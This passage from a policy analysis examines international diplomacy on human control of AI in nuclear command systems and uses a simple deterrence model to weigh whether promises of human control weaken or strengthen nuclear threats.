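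The governments that made these promises have resisted turning them into international rules. On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt the nonbinding resolution 80/23. According to the United Nations, it demanded "human control and oversight" of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against it, and China abstained. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* explains that the three Western powers objected because the text ignored the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command, while Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves first. Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) reports that the United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one a year earlier.

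Diplomacy picked up in late 2026 but produced no firmer commitment. After President Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, China affirmed in its account of the meeting that "AI must be kept under human control". The United States, in its own account, announced a dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for communicating about incidents. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) points out that these arrangements include no enforcement or verification, and compares them with the voluntary confidence-building measures of the Cold War.

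In October, officials from the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises met privately in New York. None of the five had publicly described the results when the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) appeared. On November 19, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps for managing those risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), but it repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Russia had also endorsed that sentence in January 2022, shortly before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

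### Do the promises weaken threats?

How much deterrence a guarantor loses by promising human control depends on what the rival believed beforehand. In the earlier illustration, with L = 100 and G = 3, suppose the rival thinks there is a 2% chance that a hidden machine backs the guarantor's threats. If it believes the machine would strike after 90% of invasions and launch by mistake 14% of the time, its margin for holding back is 2.64. If the rival fully believes the promise, it stops suspecting a machine, and the margin falls to 1.15. But if it had expected the machine to strike after only 17% of invasions, with the same rate of mistaken launches, the promise would barely change the margin, raising it from 1.14 to 1.15.

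Promising not to use an automated launch system can therefore weaken deterrence. In the first case, a rival that stood to gain 5 instead of 3 would hold back before the promise and invade after it. But few rivals would have based their decision on a 2% suspicion, so the loss is usually small. The United States has never claimed to have such a system, so it gives up little by promising not to use one. A government that hoped to frighten NATO with one would give up much more.

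The benefit of promising human control is probably also small. Nobody can verify the promise, and a rival that didn't fear an automated system has little to be reassured about. The promise may matter more later, because a government that has made it repeatedly would find it harder to announce an automated system in a crisis, or to bluff about having one. Doing either would also lose it some of the reputation that makes its other assurances believable.

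Promises about launch decisions also put few limits on decision support, so they don't change how much credibility a threat gains or loses from AI advice. The 2022 and 2026 statements do mention "informing" decisions, but a person can be involved at every step and still accept whatever the software produces.

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up could limit the damage from accidents without making a threat less credible. Suppose a quick explanation after a mistaken launch stops the exchange and cuts the rival's loss from 100 to 60. With p still at 17% and e at 14%, the margin for holding back would rise from 0.51 to 6.11. This would work only if the rival believed the explanation. Lin-Greenberg asks what a government should do if its adversary blames an attack on a flawed algorithm, since an adversary could make the same claim after attacking on purpose.
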